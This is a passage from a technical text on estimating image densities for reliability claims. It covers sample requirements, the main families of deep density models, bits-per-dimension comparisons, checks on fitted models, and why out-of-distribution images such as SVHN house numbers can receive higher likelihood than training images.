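Assuming that pixels depend mainly on their surroundings can also reduce the data requirement. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, assume that two distant parts of an image are independent once the pixels in a wide enough band between them are known. They represent this with a graph that links nearby pixels. The density is then a product of functions that each depend on only one clique, which is a group of pixels all linked to one another, such as a 3 by 3 patch. An estimator therefore never has to learn a function of the whole image.

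Their main theorem concerns the $L^1$ error, the absolute difference between the true and estimated densities added up over all possible images. If the density is positive everywhere and has a limited slope, the error of their neural-network estimator falls as $n^{-1/(4+r)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $r$ is the number of pixels in the largest clique. A second estimator achieves $n^{-1/(2+r)}$, which is close to the best possible rate, but it is too slow to run in practice. Without the assumption about pixels, the best rate is $n^{-1/(2+d)}$.

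None of the exponents under local dependence contains the number of pixels. CIFAR-10 images in grey have 1,024 pixels, and Vandermeulen and colleagues consider 3 by 3 patches a conservative model for them, so $r$ is 9. Ignoring constants, an $L^1$ error of 0.1 takes $10^{13}$ images with the neural network, compared with $10^{1026}$ without the assumption. (A corollary in the paper gives a faster rate of $n^{-1/9}$ for this case, but that does not follow from the theorem, which gives $n^{-1/13}$.)

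This is a large reduction, but $10^{13}$ images is still too many to collect, and larger photographs may need larger patches. For a photograph of 640 by 427 pixels, the paper suggests linking pixels up to six steps apart. If diagonal steps count, the largest clique has 49 pixels and the estimate needs $10^{53}$ images. The constants may also grow with image size, even though the exponent does not.

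Some evidence suggests that dependence between pixels is local. In 100 random CIFAR-10 images, two pixels four columns apart were clearly less correlated when a pixel next to one of them had a roughly fixed value. But a lack of correlation between two pixels does not show that whole regions are independent. For example, a pillar spanning the full height of a street image might hide the middle of a lorry. The lorry's visible ends would have matching colours, but the pixels on the pillar would give no information about that colour.

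Even an $L^1$ error of 0.1 would be too large for many reliability claims, because it allows the estimated probability of any set of images to be wrong by up to five percentage points. If night rain makes up 1% of the images, an estimate could omit it and still have an $L^1$ error below 0.1.

### From low dimension to a usable estimate

The argument that density estimation is feasible because images have a low intrinsic dimension depends, among other things, on measuring that dimension correctly. For MNIST, a density estimate needs about 18,000 images at 13 dimensions and $10^{39}$ at 152 under the simplified KDE formula, so the choice of dimension estimator determines whether the task looks easy or impossible.

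The argument also assumes that one dimension describes the whole collection. Stanczuk and colleagues' estimates range from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, use a similar method and find 125 to 596 for the classes of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images. The dimension may vary even between individual images. If half the images have a dimension of 10 and half 30, averaging the inverses gives a single figure of 15, which understates the difficulty for the second half.

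Densities are also hard to compare when some groups of images have more dimensions than others. If daytime images lie on a 40-dimensional surface and night images on a 60-dimensional one, their densities have different units, like people per metre of road and people per square metre of pavement. A higher density therefore does not necessarily mean that those images are more common.

The number of samples needed also depends on constants set by the size and shape of the surface. Data spread evenly along a curve 1,000 times as long need 1,000 times as many samples for the same relative precision at the same bandwidth, although both curves have one dimension. Kiani and colleagues prove that a curve that winds through enough of the input space can make it exponentially hard to train even a simple network on data from it. Their theorem is about learning a network's outputs, not estimating a density,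 but a long, winding curve is a problem for both. Nobody has measured the size of the surface for road images.

Even if Pope and colleagues' ImageNet estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions were right and applied to road images, the simplified formula would still give 18 million images at 25 dimensions and 100 billion at 40. If a vehicle's camera provides one roughly independent image per minute, collecting that many would take 300,000 to 1.7 billion hours of driving. However, the best possible rates describe the hardest densities of a given smoothness, and the density of real images may be easier for a suitable network to estimate. Networks trained on separate sets of about 100,000 images have learned nearly the same density.

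## Fitting a deep density model to images

A deep density model is a neural network that assigns a probability or a density to every possible image. Its architecture builds in assumptions about how pixels are related, so it may need far less data than kernel density estimation (KDE). Only some of the four main families of these models can calculate the density exactly.

### How each family calculates a density

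An autoregressive model puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives the four pixels of a tiny image probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the image's probability is their product, 0.324. This value is exact in the sense that the model's probabilities for all possible images add up to one, but those probabilities can still differ from how often a camera produces each image.

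A normalizing flow, the kind of network that de Gelder and colleagues tried on cut-ins, reversibly maps each image $x$ to a point $f(x)$. These points follow a simple distribution $p_0$, usually a bell curve in every direction. The density is again exact:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

$J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. Its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$, and more stretching gives a higher density.

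A variational autoencoder generates images from short codes $z$. Many codes could produce the same image, and adding up all their contributions would take too long. A second network, $q(z \mid x)$, therefore proposes plausible codes for the image, which gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term is high if the proposed codes reproduce the image well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of proposed codes differs from the distribution of codes used for generation. The gap between the bound and the true value varies from image to image, so of two images, the one with the higher bound may have the lower density.

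An energy model outputs a number $U(x)$, and the density is $e^{-U(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability one, but calculating it would require adding up $e^{-U}$ over every possible image. Training by denoising avoids the problem. If $y$ is an image with added Gaussian noise of variance $t$, the best estimate of the clean image is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + t\,\nabla \log p(y).$$

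The gradient $\nabla \log p$, called the score, points in the direction where the density rises fastest, and it does not depend on $Z$. A network that removes noise well has learned the score. *Natural Image Densities* (Kadkhodaie, 2024) credits this result to Tweedie and Miyasawa and uses it to generate images. Diffusion models also generate images this way.

Software computes an image's density under a diffusion model by adding up changes along a path from the image to pure noise. One version of this calculation gives the exact density for a particular way of generating images, apart from numerical error. Another uses the denoising errors to calculate a lower bound. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) derives an estimate that needs no extra computation when the model generates an image. In tests on 512 generated images from each of two models, this estimate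 had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with the exact version, so choosing one over the other hardly affects how images rank.

### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually compare density models by their average score on held-out images, in bits per dimension:

$$b = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 P(x),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The four-pixel image above scores 0.41. A model that considers all 256 brightness levels equally likely scores 8, and lower is better. If the model gives a density over pixels scaled to 0–1, the usual conversion treats the density as constant within each brightness level, which gives $b = 8 - \frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x)$.

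The score also gives the size of the image under the best compression the model allows. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so 3.36 bits per dimension corresponds to about 5.2 kilobytes, instead of 12.3 uncompressed. Improving the score by only 0.01 saves 123 bits per image and raises the probability by a factor of about $10^{37}$.

### Learning a normalised density by denoising

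In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025, revised January 2026), Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli train an energy model to directly approximate the negative log density $U(y,t) = -\log p(y \mid t)$ of a noisy image $y$ with noise variance $t$. Setting $t$ to zero gives the energy of a clean image.

They show that learning the gradient alone is not enough, using an artificial mixture of two Gaussian distributions in 1,000 dimensions. The standard deviations are 1 and 4, so nearly all samples lie close to one of two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126. A network can learn the gradient of the density near each sphere, but without data between the spheres it cannot learn the difference in density from one to the other. The two groups merge at high noise levels, so following the density from one noise level to the next recovers that difference.

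Training therefore has two objectives. The first is the ordinary denoising objective, which concerns the derivative with respect to the image:

$$\ell_1 = \mathbb{E}\left\| \nabla_y U(y,t) - \frac{y-x}{t} \right\|^2.$$

The second concerns the derivative with respect to the noise variance, and it keeps the energies consistent across noise levels:

$$\ell_2 = \mathbb{E}\left( \partial_t U(y,t) - \frac{d}{2t} + \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2} \right)^2.$$

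The network minimises the average of $\frac{t}{d}\ell_1 + \left(\frac{t}{d}\right)^2\ell_2$ over variances from $10^{-9}$ to 1,000, sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale.

If training succeeds, the energies are correct up to a single constant shared by all noise levels. At a variance of $t = 1{,}000$, an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is almost pure Gaussian noise, whose average energy is $\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,t)$. If the network's average there is 500 too high, subtracting 500 from all its energies normalises the model.

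On the artificial mixture, this method recovered the true density, while a network trained on the first objective alone failed even after its constant was adjusted. Guth and colleagues have no proof that the method works as well on photographs, and they acknowledge that the model may not be exactly normalised and that nothing controls its values away from the data. It scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with at least 3 hours and 20 minutes for a conventional diffusion model, but training took 120 hours instead of 32.

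### Comparing scores

The model scored 3.36 bits per dimension on ImageNet64, a collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Guth and colleagues list it alongside published results, including these:

| Model | Family | Type of score | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Normalizing flow | Exact | 3.81 |
| PixelCNN | Autoregressive | Exact | 3.57 |
| VDM | Diffusion | Upper bound | 3.40 |
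| Guth and colleagues | Energy model | Estimate | 3.36 |
| TarFlow | Normalizing flow | Exact | 2.99 |

They warn that such figures are often not directly comparable. Two versions of ImageNet64 exist, and the newer one shrinks the photographs more smoothly, which lowers scores by about 0.3. Converting densities to probabilities of 8-bit images can account for another 0.1 to 0.5. For diffusion models, the method used to calculate the density can change the result by up to 0.5.

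An estimate needs particular care because it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If a model's density integrated to $2^d$ instead of one, its score would look one bit per dimension better than it should.

Guth and colleagues call their result comparable to the state of the art, which seems generous. TarFlow is ahead by 0.37 even though, as far as they could tell, it was tested on the older, harder version of the dataset.

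### Two networks trained on separate images

An average score does not show whether the density of an individual image is reliable. To test reliability for individual images, Guth and colleagues split the training images into two halves, trained one network on $N$ images from each half, and compared the log densities that the two networks gave to all $2N$ images. With small training sets, the networks gave the same image very different values. The values moved closer together as $N$ grew, though more slowly for high-density images, and were nearly identical at 100,000 images. Kadkhodaie had found the same pattern in denoising networks, which memorised small training sets but learned nearly the same density from large ones.

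Agreement between the two networks shows that the result hardly depends on which images were in the training set, so the variance is low. The bias could still be high, because the networks have the same architecture, objectives and training settings, and so share any errors that these cause. Similarly, KDE with a bandwidth fixed at 1 will produce nearly identical curves from two huge samples of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but both curves will peak at 0.28, while the true density peaks at 0.40.

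Image models seem to share biases of this kind. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, trained Glow on one complicated photograph and used it to rank the test images of CIFAR-10. At two stages of training, its ranking correlated at 0.89 and 0.84 with that of a Glow model trained on the full training set. For iGPT, an autoregressive model, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.94, but for PixelCNN++ they were only 0.13. Some architectures therefore produce much the same ranking when trained on one image as when trained on the full set.

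The test with two halves is stricter because it compares values, not just ranks. The networks disagree when trained on small sets, which also shows that the data matter. But the test cannot show how much of what the networks share comes from the data and how much from their common design.

Guth and colleagues also take their low score as a sign of low bias. However, a normalised model's average score is the entropy of the data (the lowest average score any model could achieve) plus the model's error. The entropy of ImageNet64 is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the 3.36 is error.

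In a follow-up study, *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) extended the two objectives to noise that varies across an image. They added noise to a central square, then looked for the square size and noise level under which the model gave the noisy image the highest density. Their estimates were close to the true values, while a model trained without the second objective failed. This is good evidence that densities are comparable across noise levels, but it does not test whether the model gives two different clean photographs the right relative densities.

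### The shape of the learned density

To study individual images, Guth and colleagues trained a model on greyscale ImageNet64 images of 4,096 pixels each. They express log densities in decibels (dB) per dimension, calculated as $\frac{10}{d}\log_{10} p(x)$, so a difference of 1 dB per dimension changes the density by a factor of about $10^{410}$. The average log density was 11.4 dB per dimension, equivalent to 4.20 bits per dimension. On that estimate, about $10^{5180}$ of the $10^{9860}$ possible images of this size are plausible photographs.

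The log densities of the 50,000 test images spanned 34.4 dB per dimension, so the highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. In simpler models, where many parts of an image vary independently, nearly all images have about the same log density.

High-density photographs show small objects on blank backgrounds, while low-density ones are full of fine texture. Changing the brightness had little effect on the density, but raising the contrast lowered it. Among the examples shown, a plain grey image had the highest density and random noise the lowest. Other models behave similarly. When Karczewski and colleagues steered diffusion models towards the highest densities, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons.

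The local dimension also varies. Guth and colleagues measure it from the error of the best possible denoiser:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\right\|^2.$$

As in Stanczuk and colleagues' method, the denoiser leaves only the noise along the surface on which the images lie. If that surface is flat and has $m$ dimensions, the squared error is $mt$, so dividing it by $t$ gives $m$.

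For noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$, the estimated dimensions of different images covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Textured, low-density images had nearly full dimension even at fairly high noise, while simple images had far fewer dimensions even at low noise. Estimates below a variance of about $10^{-5}$ mean little because 8-bit images do not record such small differences.

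Guth and colleagues note that these dimensions are too high to explain how a network learns from only 100,000 images. Local dependence between pixels may partly explain it. Kadkhodaie built a model that predicts fine detail from a coarser version of the image and a neighbourhood as small as 9 by 9, with no loss of performance.

### Density is not frequency

The density at one image does not show how often a camera captures that kind of image, because frequency is density multiplied by the volume that kind of image occupies. In thousands of dimensions, these volumes differ far more than the frequencies do.

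Suppose 1% of a camera's 4,096-pixel images show fog and 99% show clear air, with each kind spread evenly over its own region. If a region has frequency $f$ and a typical width $r$ in each direction, its volume is roughly $r^d$, so

$$\log p = \log f - d\log r.$$

Fog reduces contrast, so suppose the region of foggy images is half as wide in every direction as the region of clear ones. Its volume is then smaller by a factor of $10^{1233}$. Although foggy images are 99 times rarer, each has about $10^{1231}$ times the density of a clear one. Per dimension, the smaller width raises the density by 3.01 dB, and the rarity lowers it by 0.005 dB.

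A plain grey image is a more extreme case. It has a very high density, but a working camera almost never produces one because the region of nearly uniform images is so small.

A frequency that contributes so little to the density is also hard to estimate from it. Estimating a frequency to within 10% requires log densities accurate to about 0.0001 dB per dimension, though Guth and colleagues give 0.0002. They put their model's error at around 0.1 dB per dimension, based on the disagreement between the two networks. Finding 300 foggy images in a random sample of 30,000 gives a share of 1.0%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points, without any density model.

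The same error undermines the use of density ratios to correct a test set's mix. This method fits one model to operational images and another to test images, then weights each test image by the ratio of the two densities. If the two sets came from the same distribution, every weight should be 1, but an error of 0.1 dB per dimension in the ratio would change that to $10^{41}$ or $10^{-41}$.

Comparisons between two versions of the same scene are more promising, because much of the effect of the content cancels out. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 image and video generators, using their denoising errors as a stand-in for negative log density. The errors for single images depended mainly on content and complexity. But when Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, or mirrored the shadows in a rendered scene, the change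 in error correlated with human ratings of naturalness, at best 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes.

An engineer might use such pairs to look for implausible lighting in a simulator. The edits have to keep the same objects and shadows, since removing a shadow can lower the error while making the scene look less natural. A naturalness rating also doesn't measure how often a scene occurs.

### Checks on a fitted model

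Before using a density model for anything in a reliability claim, an engineer should run these checks:

1. Record the number of dimensions, the pixel scale, how the images were resized, and whether the score is exact, a bound or an estimate. Compare it only with scores that match on all of these.
2. Train the same code on artificial data with a known density and a similar number of dimensions, such as the mixture of two Gaussians, and compare the values.
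3. For a diffusion model, calculate the average difference between Karczewski and colleagues' estimate and the lower bound on generated images. This difference limits the average bias of both as measures of the model's own density, but it says nothing about whether the model matches the camera.
4. Repeat the test with two halves, splitting the data by trip or location. A random split of video frames would put nearly identical images in both halves and make the agreement look better than it is.
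5. Look for memorised images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) counts a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With video, both neighbours may be frames from the same second, so near-duplicates have to be removed first or the test will miss copies.
6. Compare the ranking of images by density with their ranking by compressed file size. Karczewski and colleagues found a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the image for a collection of faces. Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 with JPEG size when they applied Guth and colleagues' released model to CIFAR-10. If the two rankings nearly match, the model's ranking adds little to what file size already shows.
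7. Generate several thousand images, have people label the conditions, and compare the shares with those in a held-out operational sample. If night rain makes up 1% of operation, 10,000 independently generated images should include about 100 examples, give or take 20. A model that produces only 40 has the wrong frequency for night rain, even if its score in bits per dimension is excellent.

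## Why unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihood than training images

A density model's likelihood does not show how often a kind of image occurs, and it may not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones either. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density to the training data and distrusting a network's output on any input with a low density. In late 2018, three research groups reported that deep density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

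### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and used it to score the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

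| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| A constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension between the test photographs and the SVHN house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a density about $10^{994}$ times higher for the house numbers. The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images cannot explain the result.

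PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal on both pairs of collections. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of faces, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training images. When trained on ImageNet, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and, by a modest margin, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking was correct when the original pairs were swapped, with Glow giving CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood after training on SVHN and FashionMNIST a lower likelihood after training on MNIST.

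SVHN images received higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the gap.

The other two groups trained models on CIFAR-10 and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image receives a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar image. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 0% means the unfamiliar image always receives the higher likelihood. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) used Glow, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN.

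| Unfamiliar images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| CelebA | 75.6% | – |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 52.4% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | – | 74.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| Noise with only two levels | – | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 upside down | 50.6% | – |

Likelihood therefore detects some unfamiliar images and fails badly on others. The size of the reversal also depends on the model. A variational autoencoder that Choi and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 42.3% at distinguishing MNIST images from FashionMNIST images, only slightly worse than chance.

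Montazeran and Köthe (2025) replicated this effect in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* by training Glow on five colour image collections. SVHN images received higher likelihoods than the training images when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA, ImageNet or a set of German traffic signs. The model trained on SVHN mostly assigned the highest likelihoods to SVHN images. Longer training made detection worse for one pair, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and traffic signs as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC fell from 63% after 50 passes through the data to 55% after 250.

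### A perfect model can reverse the order too

These results might seem to show only that the models fit badly. But the same reversal can occur with a perfect model. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the model is exactly that distribution:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

On average, $\|x\|^2$ is 3,072 for samples from the model and 0.64 × 3,072, or 1,966, for samples from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.8. The unfamiliar samples therefore score higher by half the difference, or 553 nats, on average. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The scores of the two groups have standard deviations of only 39 and 25 nats, so they hardly overlap, and the AUROC is almost zero.

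If the narrower Gaussian is the model instead, samples from the wider one have log-likelihoods 864 nats lower than the model's own samples. SVHN and CIFAR-10 show the same asymmetry.

A general identity explains both results. For data from a distribution $q$ and a model $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = \int q\log q\,dx - \int q\log\frac{q}{p}\,dx = -H(q) - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The model's own samples score $-H(p)$ on average. Data from $q$ therefore score higher whenever

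$$H(p) - H(q) > \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

In the Gaussian example, the narrower distribution has 685.5 nats less entropy and the divergence is 132.5 nats, which leaves the 553.

For a fitted model $p_\theta$ that differs from the true distribution $p$, the advantage of the unfamiliar data becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta] = H(p) - H(q) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta) - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

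Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, credit Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem with applying this decomposition to the reversal in 2022.

Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on SVHN, and that model scored 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out images of house numbers. By the identity, the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model's score of 2.389 on SVHN must therefore include a divergence of at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This model fits house numbers poorly, but it still gives them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images because their entropy is low.

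Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with the noise and was close to 100% once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. The identity predicts a change at about this level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 equals 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels, and the noise alone has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value. The noisy images have at least that much entropy, so no model can give them an average score below 3.4, close to the 3.46 that Nalisnick and colleagues' model gave CIFAR-10. However, the noise also increases the divergence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy.

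The identity shows that a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to training images. Whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would do this for images of house numbers depends on how much density the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs assigns to them, which nobody knows.

### Typical sets

The Gaussian example also illustrates one proposed explanation. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall there because the region around it has so little volume. Samples instead lie close to a shell of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. Samples from the narrower Gaussian lie near a radius of 44.3, where the density is higher than at the shell but the model almost never generates samples.

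A distribution's typical set is the region that contains nearly all of its samples. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihood than training images because this set does not coincide with the areas of highest density. An unusually high likelihood would then be as suspicious as an unusually low one. They report that a test based on this idea detects the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

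Choi and colleagues also argue that likelihood ignores typicality, but they found evidence that this is not the only explanation. A flow that fits well should map CIFAR-10 images to codes near the shell of radius 55.4. Their Glow models instead mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii from 42 to 54. When they used distance from the expected shell to detect unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 74.4% for SVHN, but only 22.9% for CelebA and 12.3% for ImageNet. Plain likelihood did much better on CelebA and ImageNet.

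This is stronger evidence against using the shell than against the idea of typicality, because distance from the shell depends only on the code and omits the stretching term in a flow's likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their Glow model gave the codes of SVHN images slightly lower likelihood than those of CIFAR-10 images, and that the stretching term caused the reversal. When they built a version of Glow with the same stretching for every image, SVHN still received higher likelihood, so the reversal can also occur without differences in stretching.

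More basically, typicality doesn't explain why images of house numbers end up in a region of high density. A typicality test based on likelihood also can't separate single images when the two collections have nearly the same range of likelihoods, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 appear to have under PixelCNN++.

### Contrast, complexity and local detail

For the constant-stretching version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap. They expanded the log density around the average image, assumed that both collections have the same average, and ignored correlations between pixels. The advantage of SVHN is then

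$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian distribution of codes and the $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights. The three numbers show how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in each colour channel, added up over all pixels. Since they are positive and the $\alpha$ values are squared, the formula predicts a reversal almost regardless of the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average and less variation.

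In a test of this, moving all the pixel values of an image towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The fog equation describes the same change when the transmission is equal at every pixel and the fog is mid-grey. A driving model trained in clear weather may therefore give foggy images a higher likelihood than clear ones, in which case an alarm for low likelihood would miss them.

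Lower variation in individual pixels probably explains only a small part of why the original Glow model gives SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. SVHN has about 82% of CIFAR-10's total pixel variance. If each pixel value followed its own Gaussian with CIFAR-10's variance, SVHN would score about 270 nats higher than CIFAR-10. The observed gap is about 2,290 nats, so most of it must come from how pixels vary together.

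*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà et al., 2019) attributes the reversal to image complexity, measured by the size of the file after compression with a format such as PNG. Smooth images compress well and receive high likelihoods. This agrees with the identity, because entropy is the shortest average length that compression can achieve. It also fits the strong correlation between likelihood and JPEG size in Guth and colleagues' model, which gave a plain grey image a very high density.

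Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* how the network itself could produce this result. Each layer of a flow such as Glow leaves half of its input values unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the other half. The network can increase the likelihood by predicting the second half from neighbouring values in the first. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost all photographs, so a network that learns to do this from images of animals and vehicles can also predict images of house numbers, often more accurately because those images are smoother. Kim and Yoon note that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed changing how the layers divide the values.

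Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders also show the reversal, so the layers of a flow cannot be the whole explanation. Like flows, autoregressive models can rely on neighbouring pixels. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) trained PixelCNN++ on 11 image collections and modified its likelihood to emphasise dependencies between distant pixels. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the modified likelihood distinguished CIFAR-10 from unfamiliar SVHN images with an AUROC of about 95%. The network had apparently learned something that distinguishes the collections, but local detail outweighed it in the ordinary likelihood.

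Turning photographs upside down does not change their entropy, so under a perfect model the upside-down photographs in the AUROC table would score lower on average than the upright ones, by exactly the divergence between the two distributions. Upside-down horses and lorries are rare in CIFAR-10, yet Glow's AUROC was 50.6%, barely above chance. The model had learned almost nothing about which way up the photographs should be. Complexity and contrast cannot explain this result, because they are the same for both sets.

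Complexity explains the likelihoods of the two-level noise better than local similarity does. Neighbouring pixels in this noise are unrelated, so a model that scored images on smoothness alone should give it a low likelihood. PixelCNN++ instead gave it slightly higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs more often than not. Each value has only two possibilities, so the noise has an entropy of at most 1 bit per value, far less than ordinary Gaussian noise.

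### Small errors and thin regions

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider estimation error a more plausible explanation than typical sets. If house numbers never occur in the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, their true density is zero and a perfect model would reject all of them. This argument does not apply to the Gaussian example because the supports of its two distributions overlap, so each can produce the other's samples.

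Zhang and colleagues also point out that if $p$ and $q$ overlap, fitting the training data perfectly would, oddly, no longer be the right aim. Montazeran and Köthe set out the argument. By a standard result in statistics, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the best way to tell samples from the two overlapping distributions apart, so a model proportional to this ratio would detect unfamiliar images better than the true density $p$.

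The error needed to cause a reversal can be extremely small. Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns a billionth of its probability to house numbers:

$$p_\theta = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,q, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-9}.$$

If the supports don't overlap, house numbers score $\log\varepsilon - H(q)$ on average and photographs score almost exactly $-H(p)$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the $\log\varepsilon$ term lowers the house numbers' score by only 30 bits per image. If their entropy is lower than the photographs' by 1 bit per dimension, or 3,072 bits per image, they still score about 3,042 bits higher. To prevent this reversal, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $10^{-925}$. No practical test could detect the error at $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, since the model would produce a house number only once in a billion samples and its average score on photographs would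 be almost perfect.

There is some direct evidence of estimation error. Choi and colleagues found that the radii of the codes varied more between separately trained Glow models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. A score that subtracts the variance of the models' log likelihoods from their average raised the AUROC for SVHN to 100%. This surprised them because their calculations with Gaussian distributions suggested that such a score should not identify atypical points. However, when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five models, SVHN still received the higher likelihood, so any errors that cause the reversal must be largely common to all five.

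*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) explains how a model can give images a high density but almost never generate them. If simple images lie near a surface with few dimensions, the region around them can be so thin that its total probability is negligible even though its density is very high. According to Montazeran and Köthe, a high likelihood then indicates a familiar image only if the local intrinsic dimension is also high. Intrinsic dimension is hard to measure, which limits how well anyone can test this explanation.

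Most of these explanations are compatible. A region that is thin in many directions has low entropy, and its images compress well. In the $\varepsilon$ example, house numbers have low entropy and lie outside the typical set. The model gives them a negligible share of its probability, and it gives them any density at all only because of an estimation error. A network can make that error by learning local correlations.

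The two explanations disagree about whether a better model would solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues' argument implies that a sufficiently accurate model would, as long as the supports do not overlap. The typical-set explanation implies that even the true density can rank unfamiliar images above training images. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhang and colleagues may well be right, although the accuracy required looks unattainable. The assumption of separate supports is much less convincing for an operational profile. Dense fog, a blank tunnel wall or a dirty lens can all occur in operation, so their true density is not zero and, as in the earlier fog example, may even be higher than that of an ordinary street scene.

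### Changing the coordinates changes the order

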